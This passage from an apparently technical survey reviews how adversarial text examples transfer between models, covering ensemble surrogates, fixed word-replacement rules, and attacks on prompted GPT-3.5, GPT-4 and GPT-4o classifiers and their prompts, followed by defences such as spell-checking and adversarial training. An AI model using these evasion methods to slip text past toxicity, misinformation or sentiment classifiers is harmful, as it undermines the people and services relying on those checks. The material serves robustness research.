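Suppose three surrogates each rate a review negative with a confidence of about 0.95. One synonym lowers the first model's confidence to 0.30 but leaves the others unchanged, so the average falls to 0.73. Another lowers all three to 0.60. An attacker targeting only the first model would choose the first synonym, which exploits a quirk of that model, while an attacker targeting the average would choose the second, which is more likely to work on a fourth model because it affects all three. Yuan and colleagues average the models' raw scores before they are converted into confidence scores, but the principle is the same.

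A genetic algorithm, separate from the genetic attack on texts, chooses the members of the ensemble. It starts with random sets of models, all the same size. In each round, it merges two sets that score well, draws a new set of the original size from the result, and sometimes swaps one model for another from the pool.

To score a set, the algorithm treats every model in the pool as a victim in turn. It looks up the rate at which each member's examples fool that victim, using the lowest rate if there are results for several attacks. It then keeps the highest rate among the members. The set's score is the average of these highest rates over all victims.

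The scoring favours models that make up for each other's weaknesses. On the average rates for AG News, a set containing an LSTM and a convolutional network would score only 19.0% against BERT-type victims, which is the LSTM's own rate. Replacing the convolutional network with RoBERTa would raise that score to about 40%. The score also takes little computation, since the algorithm needs only the table of transfer rates between pairs and doesn't have to attack an ensemble. However, the score doesn't reflect whether a set's members work unusually well or badly together.

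A senior researcher also chose ensembles by hand, starting with the best single surrogate and adding models that differed from those already chosen. In most cases, examples made on the algorithm's ensembles transferred better to the remaining models than those made on the hand-picked ones, especially when the ensembles were small. Some transfer rates exceeded the average base rate. Beyond six models, each additional model improved transfer by less.

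For AG News with PWWS, the algorithm chose two LSTMs, a BiLSTM, two convolutional networks and RoBERTa. None of the six takes only characters as input, whereas the researcher's second choice was a character-based network. Such a network adds variety, but the algorithm probably left it out because its examples transfer poorly.

### Replacement rules

Yuan and colleagues used a six-model ensemble to derive their fixed replacement rules. A rule consists of a label, a word and its replacement. To find the rules, the researchers went through the training texts and tried every permitted replacement for every word. For a text x with the correct label y, they measured how much the replacement lowered the ensemble's raw score g for y and raised its scores for the other labels:

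[g_y(x) − g_y(x′)] + Σ [g_z(x′) − g_z(x)] for all labels z other than y

Here x′ is the text after the replacement. The strength of a rule is the average of this value over all training texts with that label where the replacement is possible.

One of the rules for positive film reviews is to replace "average" with "mediocre". Suppose two positive reviews in the training data contain "average". In one, the replacement lowers the raw score for "positive" by 0.8 and raises the score for "negative" by 0.6, for a total of 1.4. In the other, the total is 1.0. The rule's strength is then 1.2. If a new review praised a film as "far from your average thriller", an attacker would change the phrase to "far from your mediocre thriller". These numbers and the review are invented.

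The attacker applies the strongest rule that fits the text, then the next strongest, until 30% of the words have changed. The table compares the rules with attacks that query the victim. The label statistics column shows rules that the researchers derived from word counts in the training data, without using any model.

| Victims | Dataset | Ensemble rules | Label statistics | PWWS | Genetic attack |
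|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 63 models | AG News | 69.0% | 39.6% | 69.1% | 82.4% |
| BERT | AG News | 33.0% | 19.7% | 33.2% | 65.5% |
| All 63 models | MR | 87.7% | 79.0% | 92.0% | 95.8% |
| BERT | MR | 58.3% | 45.1% | 78.5% | 92.8% |

On AG News, the replacement rules did as well as PWWS, which sent the victim model an average of 176 queries per text. When the victim was BERT, both fooled it on only a third of the texts. Only the genetic attack did much better, and it used 498 queries per text.

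For several reasons, these results overstate how well the rules work. All 63 victims learned from the training texts that the researchers used to find the rules, and these victims include the six models in the ensemble. The attacker also gets no feedback and so can't tell when to stop. Changing 30% of the words means replacing about 13 words in an average AG News text. Yuan and colleagues did not ask people to check whether the altered texts still fit their original labels.

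In the paper's best examples, very few changes were enough to fool the models. In an article that begins "Deal in Congress to keep tax cuts", replacing "keep" with "preserve" and "President Bush" with "Chairman Bush" fooled all 63 models. "Chairman" is the wrong title for Bush, but the article is clearly still about the same topic.

To test the method on another task, Yuan and colleagues repeated the whole process on SNLI. They tried the rules on three models that had not been used to find them and compared the results with TextFooler's. The decomposable attention model is an older model for comparing sentences, and XLNet is a pre-trained model similar to BERT.

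| Victim | Rules, no queries | TextFooler | TextFooler's queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 72.4% | 72.9% | 24.8 |
| Decomposable attention | 73.8% | 75.8% | 23.7 |
| XLNet | 68.4% | 67.7% | 24.4 |

The replacement rules came within 2 points of TextFooler each time. This is surprising for an attack that makes no queries, because TextFooler's own examples rarely transfer in most tests. But a 30% limit on changed words allows only about two changes in an average hypothesis, which leaves TextFooler little room to use the victim model's outputs. Edits that change the correct label probably also inflate both methods' success rates.

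### Bias in the training data

Yuan and colleagues attribute the rules' success to biases in the training data. Two words can mean almost the same thing but occur with different labels. Models trained on the same data are all likely to learn this difference, so a replacement that exploits it can fool all of them.

They measure the association between a word w and a label z with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which they define as

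PMI(w, z) = p(w, z) / (p(w) × p(z))

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would by chance. When "mediocre" replaces "average", the value for "positive" falls from 5.741 to 2.086 and the value for "negative" rises from 5.004 to 6.408. For the label statistics in the table above, the strength of the rule is the sum of the fall and the rise, here 3.655 + 1.404 = 5.059.

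This ratio can't exceed 2 when the two labels are equally common, as they are in MR, so the published values must involve some further calculation. The direction of the changes is still informative.

"Mediocre" is more negative than "average", so a model that treats them differently isn't necessarily making a mistake. Another rule, which is harder to defend, replaces "web" with "network" in positive reviews, because "web" seems to occur only in positive training reviews and "network" only in negative ones. Neither word describes the quality of a film, so the pattern is probably an accident of a small dataset.

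Label associations explain only part of the transfer, since rules based on word counts did worse than rules based on the ensemble. The gap was small on MR (79.0% against 87.7%) but large on AG News (39.6% against 69.0%). Yuan and colleagues suggest that the ensemble adds information about how networks behave and about the contexts in which a replacement works.

Other attacks provide independent evidence. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes words that an attacker can put in front of any text to change a model's label. On SNLI, these words closely matched those most strongly associated with a label in the training data. The words most associated with "contradiction" also worked as triggers without a search. When "tv" was put in front of hypotheses that followed from their premises, a decomposable attention model labelled only 1.45% of them correctly.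 It labelled 2.26% correctly with "no", which is much more likely than "tv" to change a sentence's meaning.

*MINIMAL* (2021) found such words on ESIM and tried them on the decomposable attention model, which has a very different design. For hypotheses that follow from the premise, accuracy fell by about as much as it had on ESIM. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022) attacked a classifier that detects unfair terms of service. Words chosen from label statistics alone also worked there, but less well than words chosen with the classifier's gradients.

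These results show that models use the associations, but not that removing them would help. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) tested this by training a model further on data in which the trigger words were spread evenly across the labels. The model became considerably more resistant to the triggers.

A shared bias can help an attacker only if the surrogate and the victim learned from similar data. This may partly explain why Na and colleagues found low transfer rates when they trained the two models on different datasets, although the models also had different designs.

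### Why rare words help

Synonym attacks also tend to replace common words with rarer ones. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) compared how often the original and replacement words occur in the training data. The replacements were rarer for every attack and dataset tested, even after excluding replacements that never occur in that data.

*Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) found that four automated attacks and people writing adversarial examples by hand all tend to replace words with less common ones, typically changing "annoying" to "galling", for example. The tendency was weakest in people. *Less is More* (2023) found that attacks also prefer replacements that make short sequences of words less common.

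Word frequency and label bias are probably connected. Replacing a word with one that never occurs in the training data hides the original from a word-based model, as a misspelling does. If the replacement occurs three times, all three may be in positive reviews, and the model may learn to treat it as praise. In both cases, another model trained on the same data has the same weakness.

### Explanations from image research

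The best-known general explanation of transfer comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues' *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argue that models rely on patterns that really do predict the label but that a small change can reverse. Models trained on the same kind of data learn many of the same patterns, so a change that reverses them can fool all of these models.

They write the two labels as y = +1 and y = −1 and treat a feature as a number f(x) computed from the input. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

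E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E stands for the average over all inputs. The feature is robust if it still tends to agree with the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each input:

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature that meets only the first condition is useful but not robust. For film reviews, one such feature might be +1 if a review contains "web", −1 if it contains "network" and 0 otherwise. It helps classify reviews in MR, but an attacker can reverse its sign by replacing one word with a synonym.

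Ilyas and colleagues tested their idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each training image very slightly so that a network gave it a different label, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They then changed the image's label in the dataset to match and trained a new network on the result. Although the labels looked wrong to people, the new network labelled 43.7% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The changes must therefore have contained real information about the categories.

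They also trained networks of five other designs on data made in this way with ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from the data were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often, as one would expect if transfer depends on shared features.

The same explanation works well for the replacement rules. An important difference from images is that people couldn't see the features in the image experiment, but anyone can see that "network" has replaced "web". Some replacements also succeed because the new word isn't in the victim model's vocabulary, not because they exploit a useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes of adversarial examples.

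Their account doesn't directly explain why BERT's examples fool LSTMs more often than the reverse. If transfer depended only on how similar two models are, swapping source and victim should make no difference. Katzir and Elovici describe this objection and answer that transfer depends on where the victim's decision boundary lies around a particular example. That is true almost by definition, and it doesn't explain why some victims' boundaries are easier to cross.

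Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, offer a more specific answer. For a small change of size ε, they show that the victim's error grows by approximately

ε × S × cos θ

S is the length of the victim's gradient, which measures how sensitive the victim is to small changes in its input. θ is the angle between the surrogate's and the victim's gradients, so cos θ is large when both models are sensitive to the same changes. If the two models swap roles, θ stays the same, but S becomes the length of the new victim's gradient. The similarity between two models is therefore the same in both directions, even when one is easier to fool.

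A third factor that Demontis and colleagues analyze is the surrogate's stability, meaning how little its errors would change if it were trained on a different sample of the same kind of data. An attack on an unstable surrogate is likely to exploit quirks of its training sample that the victim doesn't share. Simpler models tend to be more stable, and Demontis and colleagues found that they usually make better surrogates. This may help explain why TextBugger's examples transferred best from logistic regression on MR and toxic comments, though not on IMDB.

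Demontis and colleagues ran their tests on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, not on text. Their formula assumes a small change to the input, but replacing a word is a large one. They also warn against comparing gradient lengths or complexity across different types of model, as a comparison of an LSTM with BERT would require. For text, the evidence from label statistics and word frequency is more direct, but the formula shows how adversarial examples can transfer better from one model to another than in the reverse direction.

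### Diverse weights and repeated attempts

An ensemble doesn't guarantee good transfer. *SEP-Attack* tested a 2023 method by Kwon and Lee that runs TextFooler on an ensemble, and found that it fooled BERT on only 19.1% of MR texts. *SEP-Attack* tries to improve on this by varying each surrogate's weight, since the attacker doesn't know which one most resembles the victim.

The attack uses four surrogates and four sets of weights for them. It picks these sets from many random ones with a determinantal point process, a sampling method that favours sets that differ from one another. One set might give most of the weight to RoBERTa and another to an LSTM. For each set, the attack runs ten rounds of replacing words and restoring the least important ones, which gives up to 40 versions of the text.

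The attack then chooses ten versions to submit to the victim. A version that fools the surrogates only with one exact combination of words is less likely to transfer, for much the same reason that Demontis and colleagues prefer stable surrogates. The attack therefore swaps some of the new words in each version for close synonyms and gives priority to the versions that still fool the ensemble well.

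The table shows attack success rates against BERT. The surrogates were ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a convolutional network, and each method had up to ten attempts per text.

| Dataset | TextFooler on an ensemble | Replacement rules | SEP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 19.1% | 38.0% | 70.2% |
| AG News | 12.7% | 22.4% | 58.8% |
| Yelp | 27.5% | 42.7% | 93.0% |
| IMDB | 37.4% | 25.9% | 99.1% |

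*SEP-Attack* also fooled Google's commercial sentiment service on 75.3% of 100 Yelp reviews and Alibaba's on 64.1%. Neither of the other two transfer methods exceeded 19% on either service. The replacement rules did worse against BERT in these tests than in Yuan and colleagues' tests, where they reached 33.0% on AG News and 58.3% on MR. Much of the difference is probably due to the stricter limit on changes in these tests, 15% of the words instead of 30%.

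The diverse weights seem to contribute little. With random weights instead, the success rate fell from 58.8% to 57.3% on AG News, and from the 93.0% reported in the main results to 89.7% on Yelp. The paper's comparison of the attack's components gives 99.1% for the full attack on Yelp, but that is the main result for IMDB, so it may be a copying error. The paper never tests equal weights, which it criticises in earlier methods.

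Choosing the most stable versions added only 0.4 points on AG News. For texts of up to 50 words, the attack tries just one swap per version, which is too few to learn much about stability. Most of the improvement over the other methods must come from how the attack searches for replacements and from having many versions to choose from.

The success rates are also hard to compare with those from earlier studies. The convolutional network in these tests was 94.6% accurate on MR, whereas the one Jin and colleagues attacked was 78.0%. A gap this large could mean that some test texts were also in the training data, though the paper doesn't discuss this.

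The paper includes no human evaluation, and its sample texts suggest that the figures would have been lower with one. In an IMDB review, the attack changed "an engaging story" to "an implicate story" and "good performances" to "adequate performances". In a news article, it changed "the leading employers' organisation" to "the leading employing organisms". A reader could probably still identify the article's topic, but the altered review is less coherent and less positive than the original.

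## Large language models as victims

A large language model such as GPT-4 can classify texts without being trained for the task. The user writes a prompt that describes the task, lists the labels and includes the text, and the model replies with a label. Developers can also fine-tune a language model on labelled texts, which makes it similar to the BERT classifiers in earlier experiments, but larger.

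### What changes when the classifier is prompted

A prompted model needs no labelled texts, so an attacker can't train a surrogate on the same ones. Shared biases from a common training set are one of the main reasons adversarial examples transfer, and these two models are less likely to have them. A prompted model also takes word pieces as input, so misspelling a word can't reduce it to an "unknown" vector.

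Many language model services return only the reply, without the confidence scores that TextFooler needs. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) describes a query attack that asks the model how confident it is and uses the answer as a score. The stated confidence is only approximate, but in one example with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the victim, it rose for the wrong label over several word replacements before the prediction changed.

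A prompted model may also give an answer that isn't one of the listed labels. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a large set of tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, found that GPT-4 sometimes answered "neutral" when the prompt offered only "positive" and "negative". GPT-3.5 often replied that the sentence was jumbled or ungrammatical, which is a fair response to some adversarial texts. With one prompt, GPT-3.5's share of unlisted answers rose from 2.6% on the original texts to 9.8% on the altered ones. A test that accepts only the listed labels counts all of these as errors.

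Finally, the prompt is itself a piece of text, and researchers have attacked it in the same way as the texts to be classified.

### AdvGLUE: examples from BERT and RoBERTa

GLUE is a collection of language tests that developers use to compare models. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used 14 attack methods to build a harder version, AdvGLUE, from five GLUE tasks. The tasks are to classify the sentiment of a sentence (SST-2) and to judge whether two questions mean the same (QQP), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and RTE). TextFooler replaced words with synonyms, and TextBugger introduced typing errors.

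The surrogates were BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. The researchers kept an example made on one of them only if it also fooled the other two and the attack had changed no more than 15% of the words. Five Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a test on unaltered texts then labelled each remaining example, and it stayed in only if at least four of them chose the original label.

The table shows the average attack success rate against the surrogates, first for all examples and then for those that passed every filter.

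| Task | TextFooler, all | TextFooler, filtered | TextBugger, all | TextBugger, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.4% | 9.0% | 88.1% | 8.9% |
| MNLI | 61.5% | 1.6% | 69.4% | 8.9% |
| RTE | 75.7% | 8.1% | 85.9% | 10.0% |
| QNLI | 67.0% | 2.9% | 82.5% | 5.9% |
| QQP | 48.6% | 1.7% | 57.9% | 5.9% |

The paper's own breakdown doesn't support the claim in its summary that around 90% of the examples changed the meaning or misled the human workers. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples for failing to transfer or changing too many words, before the workers saw them. The workers then rejected roughly half or more of the rest, because they disagreed about the label or agreed on a new one.

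TextBugger's examples survived filtering better than TextFooler's on four of the five tasks. TextBugger contributed 933 of the 4,978 test examples, and TextFooler contributed 431. Workers also agreed more about TextBugger's texts before any filtering, which fits the earlier evidence that misspellings rarely change the correct label.

AdvGLUE is a good source of valid adversarial examples but a poor measure of how often they transfer. Its word-level examples had all fooled three models already, so they are more likely than newly generated ones to fool a fourth.

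### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE

In 2023, *DecodingTrust* evaluated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now several generations old, on the AdvGLUE test texts. The table compares their results with those Boxin Wang and colleagues had published for three fine-tuned models. Each figure is the share of examples that the victim mislabelled, averaged over the tasks.

| Victim | TextFooler examples | TextBugger examples |
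|---|---|---|
| BERT (large) | 58.0% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| DeBERTa (large) | 34.9% | 25.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 30.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4 | 24.9% | 9.4% |

Misspellings lost their effect faster than synonyms did. They did more damage than synonyms to BERT but much less to GPT-4. The comparison is slightly unfair to the first three models, which were trained on the same GLUE data as the surrogates and so probably shared some of their biases.

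These figures include mistakes that the attacks didn't cause. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4 mislabelled 12.4% of the unaltered texts and GPT-3.5 mislabelled 20.9%. Both had slightly lower error rates on TextBugger's examples, so the misspellings seem to have caused few errors or none. On TextFooler's examples, error rates were higher than on the unaltered texts, by about 12 points for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-3.5. These comparisons are rough because the mix of tasks differs between attacks.

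GPT-4 lost the most accuracy on sentiment classification. Across all the attacks in AdvGLUE, its accuracy fell from 87.4% to 69.9% on SST-2 but rose slightly on QQP, from 91.9% to 92.2%. In one example, replacing "experienced" with "skilled" reversed its prediction. A longer prompt that warned of typing errors and synonyms barely changed GPT-4's average and slightly lowered GPT-3.5's.

### AdvGLUE++: examples from open language models

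The surrogates for AdvGLUE were much smaller than GPT-4 and worked differently. *DecodingTrust* therefore made a second set of examples, AdvGLUE++, on three open language models: Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. It used TextFooler, TextBugger and three other attacks that change words. The attacks used the probability that the surrogate would continue the prompt with each possible label, in place of the classifier confidence scores they normally use.

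GPT-4's average accuracy fell to 55.6% on the examples from Alpaca, 59.0% on those from Vicuna and 63.3% on those from StableVicuna. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 49.2%, 50.4% and 59.7%. The next table gives the share of examples that each model mislabelled for the two attacks.

| Surrogate | TextFooler, GPT-4 | TextBugger, GPT-4 | TextFooler, GPT-3.5 | TextBugger, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
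| Alpaca-7B | 40.9% | 28.1% | 44.0% | 32.6% |
| Vicuna-13B | 57.2% | 34.1% | 64.6% | 45.7% |
| StableVicuna-13B | 28.9% | 35.5% | 37.1% | 40.3% |

These rates are much higher than those on AdvGLUE, perhaps partly because the surrogate and victim were more closely matched. Alpaca's developers had trained it on answers from GPT-3.5, one of the victims, which made it a partial copy of that model, much like the surrogates in model extraction.

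But invalid examples probably account for a good deal of the difference. *DecodingTrust*'s main account of AdvGLUE++ describes no human filtering like that used for AdvGLUE, and the QQP results look suspicious. On the QQP pairs altered with Alpaca as the surrogate, GPT-4 was right 23.1% of the time and GPT-3.5 24.6%. QQP has only two labels, so a model guessing at random would be right about half the time. Both models instead gave the opposite of the recorded label about three times out of four, as an accurate model would if the new words had changed whether the two questions meant the same thing. AdvGLUE's filters had removed 96.5% of TextFooler's QQP examples.

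Synonyms are less likely to change the correct label of a film review, and the attacks did far less damage on SST-2, a film-review dataset. GPT-4 mislabelled 5.6% of the unaltered SST-2 sentences, compared with 15.9% of the TextFooler examples generated against Alpaca and 13.4% of those generated against Vicuna. For TextBugger, the rates were 9.4% and 9.1%. The SST-2 examples generated against StableVicuna are an exception that is hard to explain. GPT-4 mislabelled 38.2% of them with TextFooler and 43.9% with TextBugger, but only 7% to 12% with the other three attacks.

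Some of the averages also include results based on very few texts. *DecodingTrust* concludes that TextFooler transfers best from Vicuna, partly because of success rates of 76.47% and 88.24% on one part of MNLI. Those percentages are consistent with 13 and 15 successes out of 17, and the corresponding TextBugger percentages are consistent with a total of 13 texts. These results count as much in the average as those for the other tasks.

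Researchers still use both datasets. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing language models, includes 576 texts from AdvGLUE as well as AdvGLUE++, and *Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses AdvGLUE++ to test whether compressing a model makes it less robust. Such tests take little compute and are easy to repeat. However, they measure transfer from surrogate models of 2021 and 2023, so a good score doesn't show that a model would withstand TextFooler if the attack could query it. The training data of newer models may also include the published examples.

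### Attacks on the prompt

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, turned the same attacks on the prompt and left the texts alone. The benchmark was first known as PromptBench, a name that its software library still has. For a prompt P and a dataset of texts x with labels y, the attack looks for the permitted change δ that makes the model's total error over the dataset as large as possible:

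max over δ of Σ L(f(P + δ, x), y)

L measures the error of the model's answer f. One altered prompt can therefore spoil the answers for many texts at once, whereas an ordinary adversarial example affects only itself. Zhu and colleagues measured the damage as a relative loss:

performance drop = 1 − (score with the altered prompt / score with the original prompt)

Across 13 datasets, which included translation and mathematics as well as classification, TextFooler reduced performance by an average of 31% and TextBugger by 21%. These drops are relative, so a fall in accuracy from 90% to 63% counts as 30%. On SST-2, the drops were 35% and 25%. The results varied widely, with standard deviations about as large as the averages.

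Results varied more between models than between attacks. Averaged over seven attacks, performance fell by 69% for Vicuna-13B, 51% for Llama2-13B-chat, 18% for ChatGPT, 13% for Flan-T5-large, and 8% for both UL2 and GPT-4. Flan-T5-large has only 0.8 billion parameters, so model size doesn't explain the order. Adding three worked examples to the prompt reduced the average drop from about a third to 21%.

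The figure for GPT-4 measures transfer, because attacking it directly would have cost too much. Zhu and colleagues tested it with prompts they had crafted on ChatGPT, and they warn that its apparent robustness may only mean that such prompts transfer poorly. Their other tests also suggest that transfer is weak. TextFooler's prompts from ChatGPT caused drops of 4% on Flan-T5-large and 3% on UL2, and they made Vicuna more accurate. TextFooler's prompts from Flan-T5-large and UL2 each caused an 11% drop on ChatGPT. TextBugger's prompts caused a drop of no more than 4% for any pair of models.

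Two features of the design probably make the direct results look worse. Zhu and colleagues attacked the three best of ten prompts of each type, and the best prompts usually lead partly by luck, so almost any rewording would lower their scores. About 15% of the people in a human study also didn't find the altered prompts acceptable. Besides, someone trying to slip a text past a classifier can't normally edit its prompt. Zhu and colleagues say they aimed to imitate the errors of ordinary users, and their results are best read that way.

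### Query attacks on fine-tuned models

Fine-tuned language models return confidence scores like any other classifier, so TextFooler can attack them without modification. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) tested TextFooler and seven other attacks on misinformation classifiers. The victims were a BiLSTM, BERT, and the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma. The table shows how often two of the attacks changed the label, averaged over the four victims.

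| Task | TextFooler | TextFooler's queries | BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack's queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly partisan news articles | 77% | 793 | 90% | 910 |
| Propaganda in single sentences | 72% | 62 | 72% | 76 |
| Fact-checking a claim against evidence | 70% | 110 | 83% | 153 |
| Rumours in Twitter threads | 46% | 654 | 62% | 860 |

To compare victims, Przybyła and colleagues scored each altered text from 0 to 1. A text that doesn't change the victim's label scores 0. Otherwise, the score is the text's similarity to the original in meaning multiplied by its similarity in spelling, so changes that are harder to notice score higher.

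The BiLSTM was clearly the easiest model to attack. BERT was the hardest on three of the four tasks, even though the Gemma models were generally more accurate. The gap in robustness was widest on fact-checking, where the best attack on the larger Gemma scored 27% higher than the best attack on BERT. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may be the better choice where people have a motive to evade it.

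That advice may go too far. The researchers trained all of BERT's parameters but only a small set of additional ones for Gemma, which they also ran at reduced numerical precision. Either difference could matter as much as size. In fact-checking, one new word can also make a true claim false. A more accurate model would correctly change its verdict more often in such cases, and the benchmark would count this against it. The similarity score reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In an example that the paper presents as good, an attack on the BiLSTM replaced "Despite the hysteria of the left" with "Given the hysteria of the left", which reverses the logic of the sentence.

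### GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

In 2025, Wenqiang Wang and colleagues published a transfer attack that trains its surrogate on 50 texts labelled by the victim. It provides the most direct comparison of transfer and query attacks on prompted models. The table compares it with the attack from *Confidence Elicitation* on emotional tweets and on film reviews with five grades of sentiment.

| Attack | Submissions per text | GPT-4o, tweets | GPT-4.1, tweets | GPT-4o, reviews | GPT-4.1, reviews |
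|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, one version | 1 | 40.8% | 50.3% | 32.0% | 50.8% |
| Transfer, five versions | 5 | 63.7% | 75.2% | 56.1% | 80.7% |
| Confidence elicitation | 12 to 17 | 58.0% | 60.3% | 55.6% | 66.8% |

Transferring a single text worked less well than the query attack, but transferring five worked better. The newer GPT-4.1 changed its label more often than GPT-4o in every column. These rates count any change of label, so GPT-4.1 did not necessarily make more mistakes. Some of the figures for rival attacks are unreliable. For two of these attacks, the paper prints identical GPT-4.1 results for both datasets, which suggests a copying error.

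Wang and colleagues ran TextBugger only on small classifiers, where it succeeded on 69.1% and 79.1% of the film reviews. There appears to be no published test of TextFooler or TextBugger, by query or by transfer, on the leading models of 2026. Other recent work on classification uses different attacks. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses language models to write the adversarial texts, and reports that examples made against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B also fool models that were not used in the attack. *Semantics as a Shield* (2025) tests GPT-5 as a sentiment classifier, but its attack adds instructions to the text instead of altering the words.

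### Model size and visible reasoning

Larger models again seem to handle spelling errors better, up to a point. *FLUKE* (2025) altered school mathematics problems and measured how much robustness three sizes of Llama-3.1 lost. With spelling changes, the model with 8 billion parameters lost 10%, while those with 70 billion and 405 billion lost only 2% each. Negation remained difficult at every size, with losses of 22%, 17% and 18%. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) cites an earlier study in which many language models were surprisingly robust to misspellings and synonyms. But none of these changes came from an attack that searched for the most damaging word.

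When an attacker does search, the benefit of size is less reliable. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) attacked fine-tuned classifiers with a gradient-based method, unlike TextFooler's. In the Pythia family, the attack's median success rate on IMDB fell from almost 100% against a model with 7.6 million parameters to under 20% against one with 12 billion. The Qwen2.5 family showed no such clear trend. Larger models always took more computation to attack, simply because each query takes more computation to run.

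There is even less evidence on visible reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, and Zhu and colleagues did not test it. Reasoning might help a model recognize that "fo0lish" means "foolish", but it could also carry an early misreading through to the answer. *Fragile Thoughts* cites work on this second effect, in which early errors in a chain of reasoning grow in later steps.

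Benchmarks built for short answers can't easily show how reasoning affects a model's robustness to adversarial examples. *aiXamine* extracts a label from each reply and compares it with the correct one. A model that reasons at length may lose points because the program fails to find its answer, even if the altered words didn't cause an error. A fair test would run the same model on the same altered texts with and without reasoning, and count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

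## Defences: correcting spelling, retraining and certified robustness

Defences that act on the submitted text or on the classifier itself can stop an adversarial example wherever the attacker made it. Restricting what an attacker can learn from the victim classifier does much less against an example made offline.

### Correcting the spelling

TextBugger mostly misspells words, so a spelling checker can reverse many of its changes before the text reaches the classifier. Li and colleagues tested this with a Microsoft checker that takes the surrounding words into account. The table shows TextBugger's success rate with and without the checker.

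| Service | Texts | Without checker | With checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | IMDB | 100.0% | 32.2% |
| Amazon Comprehend | IMDB | 100.0% | 20.8% |
| Google Cloud NLP | IMDB | 70.1% | 22.2% |
| Google Perspective | Toxic comments | 60.1% | 35.6% |
| ParallelDots | Toxic comments | 82.1% | 40.3% |

On Perspective, TextBugger's success rate with the spelling checker in place was still slightly higher than DeepWordBug's 33.5% without it. The checker reversed fewer than 10% of TextBugger's word replacements. It also missed many misspellings, including more than 60% of those made by swapping letters in toxic comments.

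A spelling checker does little against TextFooler, whose replacements are correctly spelled words. If TextFooler changes "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances", the checker finds no misspelling to correct. A grammar checker might catch some wrong word forms, but LanguageTool missed most of the ones that Chiang and Lee inserted.

The checker treats a transferred misspelling like any other, so it also helps against transfer attacks. But an attacker could put a checker in front of the surrogate and learn offline which misspellings survive correction. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers could also replace more words or favour the letter changes that the checker tends to miss. Their results are for TextBugger as published, and an attacker who adapted to the checker would probably do better.

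### Adding adversarial examples to the training data

In adversarial training, the defender attacks the model, adds the altered texts to the training data with their original labels, and retrains the model. Li and colleagues added 2,000 of TextBugger's texts to each training set. The retrained LSTM for IMDB mislabelled only 11.6% of the adversarial texts. Across three datasets and three models, the share mislabelled ranged from 11.0% to 28.0%. Accuracy on unaltered texts never fell by more than about four percentage points, and it sometimes rose.

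Jin and colleagues, who developed TextFooler, found a much smaller benefit when they retrained BERT with TextFooler's examples and attacked it again. After-attack accuracy rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. TextFooler also had to change more words, 21.0% instead of 16.7% on MR.

Morris and colleagues found no significant change in robustness. They used TextFooler to make 7,382 adversarial examples from the MR training set, and TFAdjusted to make 825. They then trained five models on each expanded dataset and five on the original data, starting from different random parameters, and attacked all 15. Robustness varied considerably between models with the same training data, and even between stages of training. Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model of each kind and seen an improvement by chance.

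Training on TextFooler's examples also slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered MR texts, while training on the smaller set from TFAdjusted slightly raised it. One possible reason is that some of TextFooler's texts no longer matched their original labels, so the model was trained on wrong labels, such as "positive" for "terribly jointed portrayals".

### Old examples and fresh attacks

The TextBugger and TextFooler results probably conflict because of how the defences were tested, rather than because of the attacks themselves. *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (2020) distinguishes a static test, which gives every model the same fixed set of adversarial examples, from a targeted test, which runs the attack again on each model. According to the paper, some researchers don't state which test they used, and this has led to conflicting conclusions.

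Jin and colleagues ran new attacks on their retrained models, as did Morris and colleagues. TextBugger's developers define their result as the share of adversarial samples that the retrained model mislabels and don't mention running the attack again, so they seem to have tested the model only on existing samples.

Retraining can fix a particular example without fixing the weakness behind it. Suppose a classifier is retrained on the adversarial example "Spotless performance by the actor" and now correctly labels it positive. A fresh attack would start from the original, "Perfect performance by the actor", and try other neighbours of "perfect", any of which might still fool the retrained model.

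A static test is a transfer attack, with the old model as the surrogate and the new one as the victim. Many examples fail to transfer even when the victim has no defence, as in Shen and colleagues' test with dropout. On IMDB, the examples TextBugger generated against the LSTM fooled an ordinary convolutional network only 23.8% of the time.

Some of the improvement to 11.6% could therefore come from training a new model rather than from adding adversarial texts to the training data. To find out how much, the researchers could have retrained the LSTM without those texts and tested it on the same examples.

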